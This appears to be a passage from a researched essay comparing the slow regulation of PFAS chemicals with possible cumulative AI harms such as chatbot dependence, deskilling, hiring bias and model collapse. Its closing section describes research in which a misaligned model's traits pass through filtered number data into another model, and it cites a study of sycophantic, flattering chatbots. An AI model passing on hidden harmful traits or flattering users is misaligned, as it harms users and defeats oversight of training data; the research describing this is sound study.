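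In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA used this power to ban most uses of asbestos. A federal appeals court threw out most of the ban two years later, partly because the agency had not shown that milder measures would be inadequate. For about the next 25 years, the EPA did not propose to ban another existing chemical under the same section. It had far less evidence on PFOA than on asbestos, so it had little hope of banning PFOA.

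The rule on testing was circular because the agency needed evidence of risk before it could order tests, and such evidence comes mostly from tests. By 2016 it had required tests on only about 200 of the original 62,000 chemicals. For PFAS, the studies that could have justified an order were in the files of 3M and DuPont.

New chemicals faced a little more scrutiny. A company had to notify the EPA 90 days before producing one, but it did not have to run any toxicity tests first, and it could start production if the agency did not object in time. Since Congress amended TSCA in 2016, the EPA must decide on each new chemical before a company can sell it, and it can require tests with a simple order. It also no longer has to consider cost when it judges whether a risk is unreasonable.

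### The duty to report and the DuPont case

One provision of TSCA could have given the EPA evidence of harm. Under section 8(e), a company that obtains information "which reasonably supports the conclusion" that its chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment must tell the EPA immediately. In 1978 the agency interpreted "immediately" as within 15 working days. The duty applies to old chemicals as well as new ones. However, the company's own staff are the first to judge whether a finding is serious enough to report.

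DuPont's conduct shows how much depended on that judgement. In 1981 the company found PFOA in the blood of a pregnant employee and in her baby, which meant the chemical could cross the placenta. By 1991 it also knew that PFOA in a local public water supply exceeded the company's own safety guideline. It reported neither finding, and the EPA learned of them only in 2001, when Bilott, the Tennants' lawyer, sent regulators a 972-page submission based on DuPont's documents.

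The agency brought a case in 2004 and settled it in December 2005. DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects, without admitting that it had broken the law. It argued that the 1981 result showed where the chemical went, not that it had injured anyone. That argument was weak, because DuPont had moved women away from PFOA in 1981, but no court ruled on it.

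The EPA called this the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever won. DuPont's products made with PFOA brought in roughly $1 billion a year, so the whole settlement equaled about six days of those sales. The law allowed penalties of up to $25,000 for each day of a violation, so withholding a single report from 1981 to 2001 could in theory have cost DuPont about $180 million. Time limits on penalties might have prevented the agency from collecting most of that.

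A company that thinks only about money will compare the cost of disclosure with the expected penalty for not disclosing, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. With a fine of $16.5 million and a one in four chance of getting caught, the expected penalty is about $4 million. DuPont would have lost more revenue than that if disclosure had reduced its sales by half a percent for one year. Nothing suggests that DuPont's managers made this calculation, but a fine of this size gave them little reason to report.

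Private lawsuits eventually cost far more. In 2017, DuPont and its spinoff Chemours agreed to pay $671 million to about 3,500 people near the Teflon plant. In 2023, 3M agreed to pay American water suppliers at least $10.3 billion. A manager deciding in 1981 whether to report a blood test would have had trouble foreseeing either sum.

Companies in the industry commonly failed to report. In the early 1990s, when the EPA offered them reduced penalties for late reports, they handed over more than 10,000 studies and other documents. In 2006, 3M paid about $1.5 million to settle 244 alleged violations of TSCA, some of which concerned late reports of substantial risk.

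### The voluntary phase-out and GenX

3M announced in May 2000 that it would stop making PFOS and PFOA, and it had largely done so by 2002. DuPont, which had been buying its PFOA from 3M, began making its own. In January 2006 the EPA asked DuPont and seven other companies to cut their emissions of PFOA and related long-chain chemicals, and the amounts in their products, to 95 percent below 2000 levels by 2010, and to work towards eliminating these chemicals by 2015. All eight agreed and later reported that they had met the targets.

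A voluntary programme appealed to the EPA because the agency did not have to prove an unreasonable risk first. Between 1999–2000 and 2017–2018, average levels in Americans' blood fell by more than 85 percent for PFOS and more than 70 percent for PFOA. In retired 3M workers, PFOS had a half-life of 5.4 years. At that rate, levels would have fallen by 87 percent by 2018 if intake had stopped completely in 2002. Much of the improvement in PFOS came from 3M's earlier withdrawal rather than from the programme.

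The agreement had two large gaps. It did not bind companies outside the group, and PFOA production in China grew as US production declined. It also did not settle what manufacturers should use instead.

DuPont replaced PFOA with GenX, a shorter molecule that also works like a soap, keeping the ingredients of Teflon mixed in water during manufacture. The EPA reviewed GenX as a new chemical and in 2009 allowed DuPont to make it on condition that the company captured 99 percent of its releases and did further tests. But that condition did not cover GenX formed as a by-product of other processes, which DuPont's plant near Fayetteville, North Carolina, had been discharging into the Cape Fear River since about 1980. Researchers who sampled the river in 2013 found an average of 631 parts per trillion of GenX near a drinking-water intake downstream. Residents of Wilmington, who drank the water, learned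 of the contamination from their local newspaper in June 2017.

GenX is the usual example of regrettable substitution, the replacement of a restricted substance with a similar one that turns out to do similar harm. The description is mostly fair, although GenX leaves the body within days and so does not build up in people as PFOA, the chemical it replaced, does. It is just as persistent in rivers, and it damages the liver in laboratory animals. In 2021 the EPA set the safe daily dose of GenX at 3 nanograms per kilogram of body weight, stricter than the 20 it had allowed for PFOA in 2016. By 2024 it had cut the PFOA figure to 0.03. On the agency's latest numbers, GenX is about a hundred times less potent than PFOA, but anyone who compared the two in 2021 would have concluded that GenX was worse.

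This time DuPont did report its findings, sending the EPA 16 notices about GenX under section 8(e) between 2006 and 2013, including one about tumours in rats. Section 8(e) does not require the agency to act on such notices, and the EPA set no limit on GenX in drinking water until 2024.

### From advice to a binding limit

The EPA's figures for PFOA and PFOS in drinking water changed enormously within 15 years. All are in parts per trillion.

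| Year | PFOA | PFOS | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 400 | 200 | Advisory, for short-term exposure |
| 2016 | 70 for both combined | 70 for both combined | Advisory, for lifetime exposure |
| 2022 | 0.004 | 0.02 | Advisory, interim |
| 2024 | 4 | 4 | Binding, with compliance due by 2029 |

An advisory tells states and water suppliers what level the EPA considers safe, but a supplier that exceeds that level breaks no federal law. So until 2024, an American town could deliver water with any amount of PFOA in it unless its state had set a limit.

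The EPA cut its advisory level for PFOA by a factor of 100,000 between 2009 and 2022, chiefly because it changed the evidence it relied on. It had based the older figures on effects in animals. For the 2022 figures, it used the research on children's antibodies that Grandjean and his colleagues had begun, which pointed to harm at levels ordinarily found in people's blood.

No laboratory could reliably measure the advisory level of 0.004 parts per trillion. The binding limit, set two years later, is 4 parts per trillion, which is a thousand times higher and about the lowest concentration that ordinary laboratories can measure consistently. The Safe Drinking Water Act requires the EPA to name a goal at which it expects no harm, and then to set the limit as close to that goal as is feasible. The goal for both chemicals is zero because the EPA considers them likely to cause cancer. A town's water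 can therefore meet the limit and still contain more of these chemicals than the EPA estimates is safe.

The EPA's procedure for setting drinking water limits on PFOA and PFOS took 15 years. The agency listed both chemicals as candidates for regulation in 2009 and had water suppliers test for them from 2013 to 2015. Suppliers had to report PFOA only at 20 parts per trillion or more and PFOS only at 40 or more. A town whose water contained 15 parts per trillion of PFOA, almost four times the later limit, therefore counted as having none. The agency formally decided to regulate the two chemicals in 2021, proposed limits in 2023 and adopted them in 2024.

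The 2024 rule also set limits of 10 parts per trillion for GenX, PFHxS and a third chemical, PFNA. For mixtures of these with a fourth, PFBS, it used a "hazard index", which adds up each chemical's concentration as a fraction of its own safe level:

HI = GenX/10 + PFHxS/10 + PFNA/10 + PFBS/2000

Water that contains two or more of the four exceeds the limit if the sum is greater than 1. For example, water with 6 parts per trillion of GenX and 6 of PFHxS is below the limit for each chemical, but its index is 1.2.

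### The 2026 proposals and the court cases

The Trump administration wants to keep the limits for PFOA and PFOS and drop the rest. *PFAS in Drinking Water*, from the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, describes two rules that the EPA proposed on 18 May 2026. One would rescind the limits on GenX, PFHxS and PFNA, along with the hazard index. The other would let water suppliers request two more years, until 2031, to meet the limits for PFOA and PFOS. The EPA's *Proposed PFOA and PFOS Compliance Extension Rule* (2026) says many suppliers need the extra time to measure the contamination, build and test equipment, raise money and find staff. Public comment closed on 20 July, but both rules were still proposals in October, so the 2024 limits and the 2029 deadline remain law.

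The agency has also tried to remove the four other standards through the courts. The American Water Works Association, which represents water suppliers, challenged the 2024 rule in the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit. The EPA at first defended the rule, but in September 2025 it asked the judges to strike down that part of it, arguing that the agency had failed to follow the Act's procedures for public comment. In January 2026 the court refused to do so without a full hearing, because the merits were "not so clear as to warrant summary action". In March it also refused to set that part of the case aside. The judges heard oral argument on 18 September, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, and the case is still pending.

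The procedural argument matters because the Safe Drinking Water Act does not let the EPA weaken a limit when it revises one. If the agency's 2024 decision to regulate the four chemicals was invalid from the start, it can argue that there is no valid limit to weaken. The EPA could still regulate them later, and its draft list of candidates from April 2026 includes PFAS. But a new rule would have to go through the procedure that took 15 years for PFOA and PFOS.

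If both proposals succeed, the United States will keep its national limits on PFOA and PFOS, which its main manufacturers have stopped making, and lose its limits on GenX and PFHxS, which manufacturers adopted as substitutes. The remaining limits would still do a lot of good because PFOA and PFOS from past production are still in the water, but they would do little to discourage manufacturers from making another substitution.

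One American measure has survived a court challenge. In April 2024 the EPA designated PFOA and PFOS as hazardous substances under the Superfund law, which lets the government make polluters pay for clean-up. Waste companies sued, arguing that the agency had exceeded its authority and made them liable. The D.C. Circuit rejected their case in August 2026 (Quinn, 2026, *Judges reject waste sector challenge to EPA’s PFAS hazardous designation*).

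### One chemical at a time or all together

American regulators have dealt with PFAS mostly one at a time, and each decision has needed its own evidence on toxicity. REACH, the European Union's main chemicals law, should have made this easier. Under its "no data, no market" principle, a company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a chemical a year must register it and supply safety data. Older chemicals got extra time to comply, in some cases until 2018, but no permanent exemption like the one in TSCA.

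In practice, REACH has produced much less information about PFAS than its principle of "no data, no market" suggests. Companies need to supply only limited data on chemicals they sell in small amounts, and they do not have to register polymers such as Teflon. Officials must still show that a chemical's risk is unacceptable before they can restrict it. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU approach to PFAS (“forever chemicals”)* (2026), published in November, credits the EU with acting early but concludes that the principle has largely remained a theory for PFAS. The law has not generated enough information to assess the dangers of most PFAS.

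The European Court of Auditors also found that restricting one PFAS takes five years on average, and that companies often then switch to another. About 1,400 PFAS are in production and use. If officials worked on twenty at once at that pace, restricting them all would take 350 years. The EU has so far covered a few chemicals and small groups, starting with PFOS, then PFOA and PFHxS. Générations Futures' *PFAS : les PFCA à chaîne longue (C9 à C21)* (2026) describes the latest addition, a final regulation that puts relatives of PFOA with 9 to 21 carbon atoms on the EU's list of persistent organic pollutants.

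Regulating PFAS as a class would reverse the procedure. The government would restrict every chemical with the shared structure, and a manufacturer that wanted to keep using one would have to justify an exemption. Manufacturers would no longer have an incentive to switch to a closely related chemical, and officials wouldn't have to wait for separate toxicity studies of each substance. The main justification is that all PFAS, or the substances they break down into, are persistent. In the United States, Maine and Minnesota have passed laws that will ban PFAS in most products from 2032 unless the use is unavoidable.

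In January 2023, authorities in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden proposed an EU-wide restriction on all PFAS in all uses except firefighting foams, which the EU restricted separately in October 2025. Two committees at the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) had to assess the proposal. The committee on risk finished in March 2026 and the committee on economic effects on 19 November, almost five and a half years after the formal process began, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*.

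Both committees agree that the EU needs a broad restriction, but they differ on its form. Linklaters' *EU universal PFAS restriction process enters its decisive phase* explains that the risk committee favoured a full ban on scientific grounds, while the economic committee preferred a ban with exemptions for particular uses. Neither opinion is law. According to Arnold & Porter's *ECHA Committees Advance Broad PFAS Restriction Under REACH* (2026), the European Commission must now draft the restriction and put it to the member states, and the European Parliament and the Council will then examine it. The Commission's proposal is due in early 2027.

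A class-wide rule can therefore also be slow. The European Court of Auditors noted that the EU has begun no other PFAS restriction since the five countries' proposal, and that some member states have passed stricter laws instead of waiting. The auditors want a faster decision, with a target of 2027. They also found that a third of member states made no specific checks on compliance with existing PFAS restrictions between 2020 and 2025. A broader ban will achieve little in those countries unless someone inspects the products.

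### The objections and the replies

Water suppliers object mainly to the cost. They did not make PFAS or profit from them, yet their customers will have to pay for the treatment. The EPA estimated in 2024 that the rule would cost about $1.5 billion a year and produce benefits worth about the same. The American Water Works Association had estimated that the proposed version would cost more than $3.8 billion a year. If the association is right, the costs are more than twice the benefits that the EPA could express in dollars.

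Supporters of the rule reply that the EPA left out benefits it could not put a price on, including those to the immune system, and that 3M's settlement and federal grants will cover part of the cost. They can also point out that delay does not make treatment cheaper and means people drink contaminated water for longer. Both sides should want factories to release less PFAS, since water suppliers would then have less to remove. But the EPA has made little progress on reducing these releases. Two former officials told PBS News that the Trump administration had stalled a study of which industries discharge PFAS (*Trump administration stalled a survey of PFAS in wastewater*, 2026).

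Water suppliers have a similar complaint about the Superfund law, which can make a company liable for contamination it did not originally cause. The EPA said in 2024 that it did not intend to pursue water utilities, but other companies can still sue them. Westerling notes in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's Hazardous Substance Designation For PFOA, PFOS* that the August ruling left this concern unresolved. Congress could fix it by exempting utilities, which would not weaken the case against the manufacturers.

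Industrial users say that they cannot do without some PFAS. A study for the European Parliament found that substitution was often not technically feasible in aerospace, defence, green energy and semiconductors, according to CDX's *Regulatory News*. It recommended exemptions without a time limit for critical sectors. The five countries had already proposed exemptions of 5 or 12 years for uses without ready alternatives. Unlike a permanent exemption, a time limit gives companies a reason to look for a substitute, but nobody can guarantee that chemists will find one in 12 years. For uses such as ski wax, failure to find a good substitute would not matter much.

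The scientific objection to a single rule is that PFAS differ too much, for instance in how long they stay in the body. Manufacturers make this argument most often about fluoropolymers such as Teflon, whose molecules are too large to pass easily into the body. Germany's government appears to agree. In a March 2026 strategy, it called for distinguishing among PFAS and treating fluoropolymers separately, LexBlog reported. However, a German authority was one of the five that had proposed the general restriction.

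The objection holds for a finished frying pan, but it is much weaker for the factory, because manufacturers used PFOA, and later GenX, to make these polymers. The people near Parkersburg drank water contaminated by the production of a plastic that was itself fairly harmless. A rule could exempt fluoropolymers on condition that their makers prevent such releases, but officials would then have to check every plant, and the 2009 GenX order shows that such conditions can leave large gaps.

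## Which AI harms might build up unnoticed, and how strong is the evidence?

Regulators were slow to act on PFAS even though they could eventually measure the chemicals in water and blood. Nobody has an equivalent measurement for most of the slow harms that people attribute to AI. The chemical history does suggest what to look for, because the harm from PFAS had four properties that kept it out of sight:

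- Delay: the effect appears long after exposure begins, as cancers do.
- Thin spread: the effect is small or rare in any one person, but a great many people are exposed.
- Difficult attribution: the effect looks like something with other common causes, as high cholesterol does.
- Persistence: the effect remains after its cause has gone, as PFOS stays in the body for years.

These four properties show how easily a harm could escape notice, but not whether it exists, since an invented harm could have all four. Each of the five candidates below therefore also needs evidence that AI is causing the effect, and the quality of that evidence varies widely.

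### Emotional dependence on chatbots

In March 2025, researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published one of the first large trials on this question, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025). They had 981 adults use ChatGPT daily for four weeks, and randomly assigned them to text or voice and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. None of these assignments had a significant effect on loneliness, dependence or time spent with other people. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more ended the month worse off, but this may be because lonely people talk to chatbots more. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it could not measure the effect of using one.

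A longer survey gives some support to the idea that chatbot use makes people lonelier, and also that loneliness leads people to use chatbots. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year and, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, surveyed them four times. People who increased their social use of chatbots later reported more emotional isolation on a single question. Chatbot use predicted no significant change on a broader and more stable measure of social connection, but people who felt less connected later used chatbots more. The analysis was exploratory, and Folk and Dunn urge caution.

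Studies of dedicated companion apps have mostly found worse outcomes among heavier users. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented personas, and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. Users who were more engaged with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with people in person and had lower well-being. Use at the start had no significant direct association with well-being a year later. The indirect association, through continued use, was tiny, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people ordinarily differ from one another). The second survey measured chatbot use, social life and well-being at the same time, so the pattern it found may have arisen because people who were already unhappy and isolated kept using the app.

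Two other studies have the same difficulty. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes lower well-being among Character.AI users who had small social networks and sought emotional support from the app. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that Reddit posts by users of the companion app Replika contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of comparison groups. But many of the 18 AI companion users the researchers interviewed said they had turned to one while lonely or grieving, or after a breakup. People in those circumstances might well have shown more distress in their posts even without a companion app.

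Trials that assign people to use a companion chatbot avoid this problem, and their results are more reassuring. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to either chat with a companion or play word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on their social health or relationships. Four weeks after the study, the word games had been more habit-forming than the companion, according to the overview *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). However, with so few participants, the trial could easily have missed a small effect.

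Some results are favourable. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues (2026), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and better than watching YouTube videos. In a week-long study, people felt less lonely after each session. But these improvements were momentary, and someone who feels better after every conversation may still be no less lonely a year later.

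The most informative of these trials varied the "dose" of a chatbot's warmth. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it more or less inclined to befriend the user. They divided 2,028 British adults among five versions, from coldest to warmest. Participants talked with their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one conversation.

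People who talked to the friendlier versions of the AI were sadder about conversations ending, by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and the gap widened over the month. They also found these versions less engaging over time. About 23 percent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern that also occurs in addiction. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who used a friendly version instead of a cold one, one more would show this pattern. However, friendliness had no detectable effect on emotional health after a month (0.00 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05), so a large effect over that period is unlikely.

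In the chatbot trial, attachment peaked at a moderate level of friendliness and was lower in the warmest version, perhaps because people found it off-putting. This dose–response relation also differs from the one regulators usually assume for radiation, in which risk is proportional to the dose all the way down to zero, as Bogen explains in Elicitation. A company that toned down an extremely friendly chatbot might therefore make its users more attached. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was fairly close to the peak.

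Another approach is to take AI away from people who already use it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users, most of whom used it for practical tasks. They randomly assigned some to give up AI assistants for two weeks and others for one day. The two-week group became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group and reported seeing more people in person. Some said they had asked family or colleagues for help they would otherwise have got from AI. Their emotional state and broader well-being did not change significantly.

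An effect of this size is too small for an individual to notice. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who gave up AI for two weeks would be less lonely about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect. There are also reasons to doubt the result. The researchers chose a sample size to detect an effect three times as large. Participants knew which group they were in, and those in the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus for abstaining, compared with less than $6 for the others. About 26 percent of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14 percent of the two-week group. Zhao and colleagues got similar results after reweighting the data to correct for this, but such corrections don't always work.

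The way a chatbot talks may also affect how people feel about their interactions with each other. In a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans, some participants discussed personal problems with a flattering AI and others with a neutral one (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*). Those with the flattering AI rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. They spent just as much time with other people as the neutral group did. Because the comparison was with a neutral AI, part of the gap could come from neutral advice raising satisfaction.

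The harm from dependence on chatbots is thinly spread and hard to attribute, because the measured effects are small and loneliness has many causes. It is unclear whether the harm is delayed. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from giving up AI, as one would expect if the harm built up over time. However, the minutes they spent on it each day made no difference, and early adopters may differ from other people in ways unrelated to AI. It also looks doubtful that the harm persists, at least for loneliness, which eased within two weeks, whereas PFAS levels would hardly have changed in that time.

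### Loss of skill and learning

A study published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology* in August 2025 seemed to show doctors losing a skill within three months of the introduction of AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that had started using AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 that doctors performed without AI in the three months afterwards. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

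The drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) means the doctors would have found adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per thousand. The doctors were experienced; Zhou (2025), reviewing the study in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that all 19 had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

This was an observational study, so the two groups of patients may have differed in ways that the researchers did not record. Zhou points out that it is unclear whether chance alone decided who was examined without AI in the later period. The study also did not report how long doctors spent looking, which affects how much they find. The later group contained more men, who are more likely than women to have adenomas, so detection should have risen slightly, which makes the result harder to dismiss. But the number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly,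 and doctors found cancers about as often as before.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct study of whether doctors lose skill after exposure to AI. The review lists seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients as possible explanations for the Polish result.

In June 2026 a Norwegian team published a prospective trial with a different result (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The team followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The team measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

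| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. The inexperienced doctors found more while using it, but they lost much of that gain afterwards, and the rest was not statistically significant.

The two studies contradict each other less than they appear to. The Polish doctors were still using AI in some of their examinations when the researchers measured their performance without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may disappear once doctors go back to working without AI. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a moderate loss. Among experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth were 7 percent lower after they stopped using AI than before they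 started, with a confidence interval from 24 percent lower to 12 percent higher. Several of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase.

Even if the Polish result is right, a clinic that always uses AI might find more adenomas overall. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 percent of examinations with AI and 36.7 percent without. Budzyń and colleagues wonder whether some of that advantage arose because exposure to AI had made doctors worse without it. Nobody has shown this, but it would repeat the problem with the Red Cross blood, where the comparison group had also been exposed.

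Students may be more vulnerable than experienced doctors because they have not yet learned the skill. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a randomised trial with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students over four mathematics sessions. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17 percent lower in an exam taken without AI. A third group, whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers, did about as well in the exam as the students who had practised without AI. The ordinary chatbot seems to have done the students' practice for them, though four sessions are too few to show whether they would have caught up.

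Three randomised trials of AI tutors from 2026 had mixed results. In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (June 2026), Google DeepMind reported that eight weeks of teacher-led lessons with its Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations. In *One Click Away* (August 2026), Oreopoulos and Low studied Khan Academy's exercises with an AI tutor in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Students seldom used the tutor, and the gains were small, much like those from the exercises without it. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (October 2026), Liu and colleagues compared sections of the same courses taught by 30 instructors at an American university. Final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in sections with access to a tutor.

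Supervision may explain the differences between the trials as much as the software does. In Sierra Leone a teacher led the sessions, so the gain came from the lessons as a whole, not just the tutor. The university students may have used their tutor to avoid practising, but final grades can't show whether they did, and grades also depend on how instructors mark. None of these trials shows what happens to a skill over several years. But if school systems adopt tutors like the one in the university trial, ordinary exams could detect the damage within a term, far sooner than anyone detected the harm from PFAS.

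A patient whose doctor misses an adenoma may develop cancer years later and would have no way of knowing that AI had played a part. The harm would also be spread thinly across patients. A clinic that records its detection rates could notice the decline much more easily. Whether the loss persists depends on which doctors or students lose the skill. The Norwegian results are evidence against lasting loss in people who learned to work without AI, but they don't show what happens to people who never learn to.

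### Small biases in hiring tools

Bogen used the example of hiring software that ranks some applicants slightly lower, but gave no data to support it. There is now a fair amount of evidence that language models can rank people this way, but much less about what happens in real hiring.

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan had three language models match more than 500 résumés to more than 500 job descriptions, changing only the names on the résumés. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85 percent of the tests and names associated with women in 11 percent. These percentages measure how often a preference appeared, not how large it was. The researchers tested models that companies could use to build a hiring tool, not hiring products in use.

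In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), Jiafu An and colleagues had five well-known models score about 361,000 invented résumés. The models gave higher scores to women and lower scores to Black men than to otherwise similar candidates. If employers had hired by a cut-off score, these differences would have changed a candidate's chance of getting the job by roughly 1 to 3 percentage points. The two studies' results match on race but differ on gender, so the direction of the bias depends on the model and the task. The results also may not apply to the many newer models released since then.

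Human recruiters are biased too, so replacing them with software does not necessarily make hiring more biased. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies for *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). Applicants with distinctively Black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to hear back than those with distinctively white names. An and colleagues found gaps of about the same size in the models.

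The Kline experiment also gives an idea of how hard such a bias is to detect. If employers contact 25 percent of one group and 23 percent of another, a researcher needs about 7,000 applications from each group, far more than any job seeker sends, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Derek Mobley, who is suing the software company Workday, says he applied for more than a hundred jobs through its system and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he had applied, which he took as a sign that a machine had made the decision. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let him invite other applicants over 40 to join an age discrimination claim, but did not decide whether the software was biased.

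AI poses a distinctive risk in hiring because many employers may buy the same tool. Suppose ten employers each interview 10 percent of the same pool of applicants. If they judge independently, a typical applicant has a 35 percent chance of getting no interviews (0.9^10). If all ten use the same ranking and want the same things, 90 percent of applicants get no interviews and the other 10 percent get ten each. The average is one interview per applicant in both cases, so auditing any single employer would not reveal the difference.

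Connor Toups and colleagues found a milder version of this in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023). Competing commercial systems for recognising speech, images and text failed on the same people or inputs more often than chance would predict. Some inputs are harder than others, which explains part of the overlap. The study did not cover hiring, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't show that employers' tools reject the same people.

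Indirect evidence suggests that the damage could last. *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz, 2012) found that Canadian graduates who entered the job market in a recession earned about 9 percent less at first and took around ten years to catch up. A recession is a much bigger shock than a slightly lower ranking, but fewer interviews could have some of the same effects, such as a worse first job. Hiring bias easily meets the tests of thin spread and difficult attribution, and it is plausible that the harm persists. The bias acts immediately, but its effect on a career may take years to add up.

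### Narrowing of shared text and knowledge

People write with AI, other people read the result, and developers train new models on it. If each step removes a little variety or adds a few errors, the stock of human writing could slowly get worse. This would harm a shared resource more than any particular person.

AI text is already common in some kinds of writing. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Dmitry Kobak and colleagues, 2025) searched 15 million biomedical abstracts for words that language models overuse. It estimated that researchers had used a model on at least 13.5 percent of the abstracts from 2024. This measures exposure rather than harm. For the many researchers whose first language isn't English, the help may simply have made their papers easier to read.

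In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser tested whether using AI ideas makes stories less varied. They asked 293 people to write a very short story in one sitting, some with ideas from a language model. Readers rated stories by people who could get up to five AI ideas as about 8 percent more novel than those written without AI. But stories written with AI ideas were also around 10 percent more similar to each other. Each writer had a good reason to use the AI, and the loss of variety was visible only when the stories were compared. All the ideas came from one model, though, and writers who use different models or give them more detailed instructions might produce more varied work.

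AI may also reduce how much people write down for others. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), by Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, examines Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity fell by about 25 percent relative to similar sites in Russia and China, where fewer people had access to ChatGPT, and to mathematics forums, where it was then less useful. The quality of posts did not fall noticeably. The people who left may have been getting faster answers in private, which helps them but leaves no public answer for others to find. Some of the decline may also have come from problems at Stack Overflow that the comparison sites did not share.

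Model collapse is the most dramatic version of this worry. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. Rare content disappeared first. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

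The result depends heavily on throwing away the original text. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared the alternatives in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), partly with a simple statistical model in which each generation learns from data that the previous one produced. If new data replace the old, the error after n generations is

error(n) = n × error(1).

If the new data are added to the old, it is at most

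error(n) = (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × error(1).

After ten generations, the error in the first case is ten times its initial value. In the second case, it is at most about 1.55 times its initial value, and it never exceeds about 1.65 times, however many generations follow. Developers are closer to the second case because they can keep old text and filter new text. On this evidence, total collapse is unlikely, but a modest loss of rare knowledge remains possible.

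Filtering training data may not remove everything that one model passes on to another. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that was not a number and trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. The second copy named the owl as its favourite animal in more than 60 percent of answers, up from 12 percent before the training. They repeated the experiment with a model trained to behave badly, and again filtered the numbers. A copy trained on those numbers gave harmful answers to about 10 percent of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1 percent for controls.

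This result is alarming for anyone who relies on inspecting training data, but the traits passed reliably only between models that started from the same or a very similar base, so they would not spread freely from one company's models to another's. The experiments also used data that came entirely from one model, whereas internet text comes from many sources. Nobody has linked this mechanism to any harm to ordinary users.

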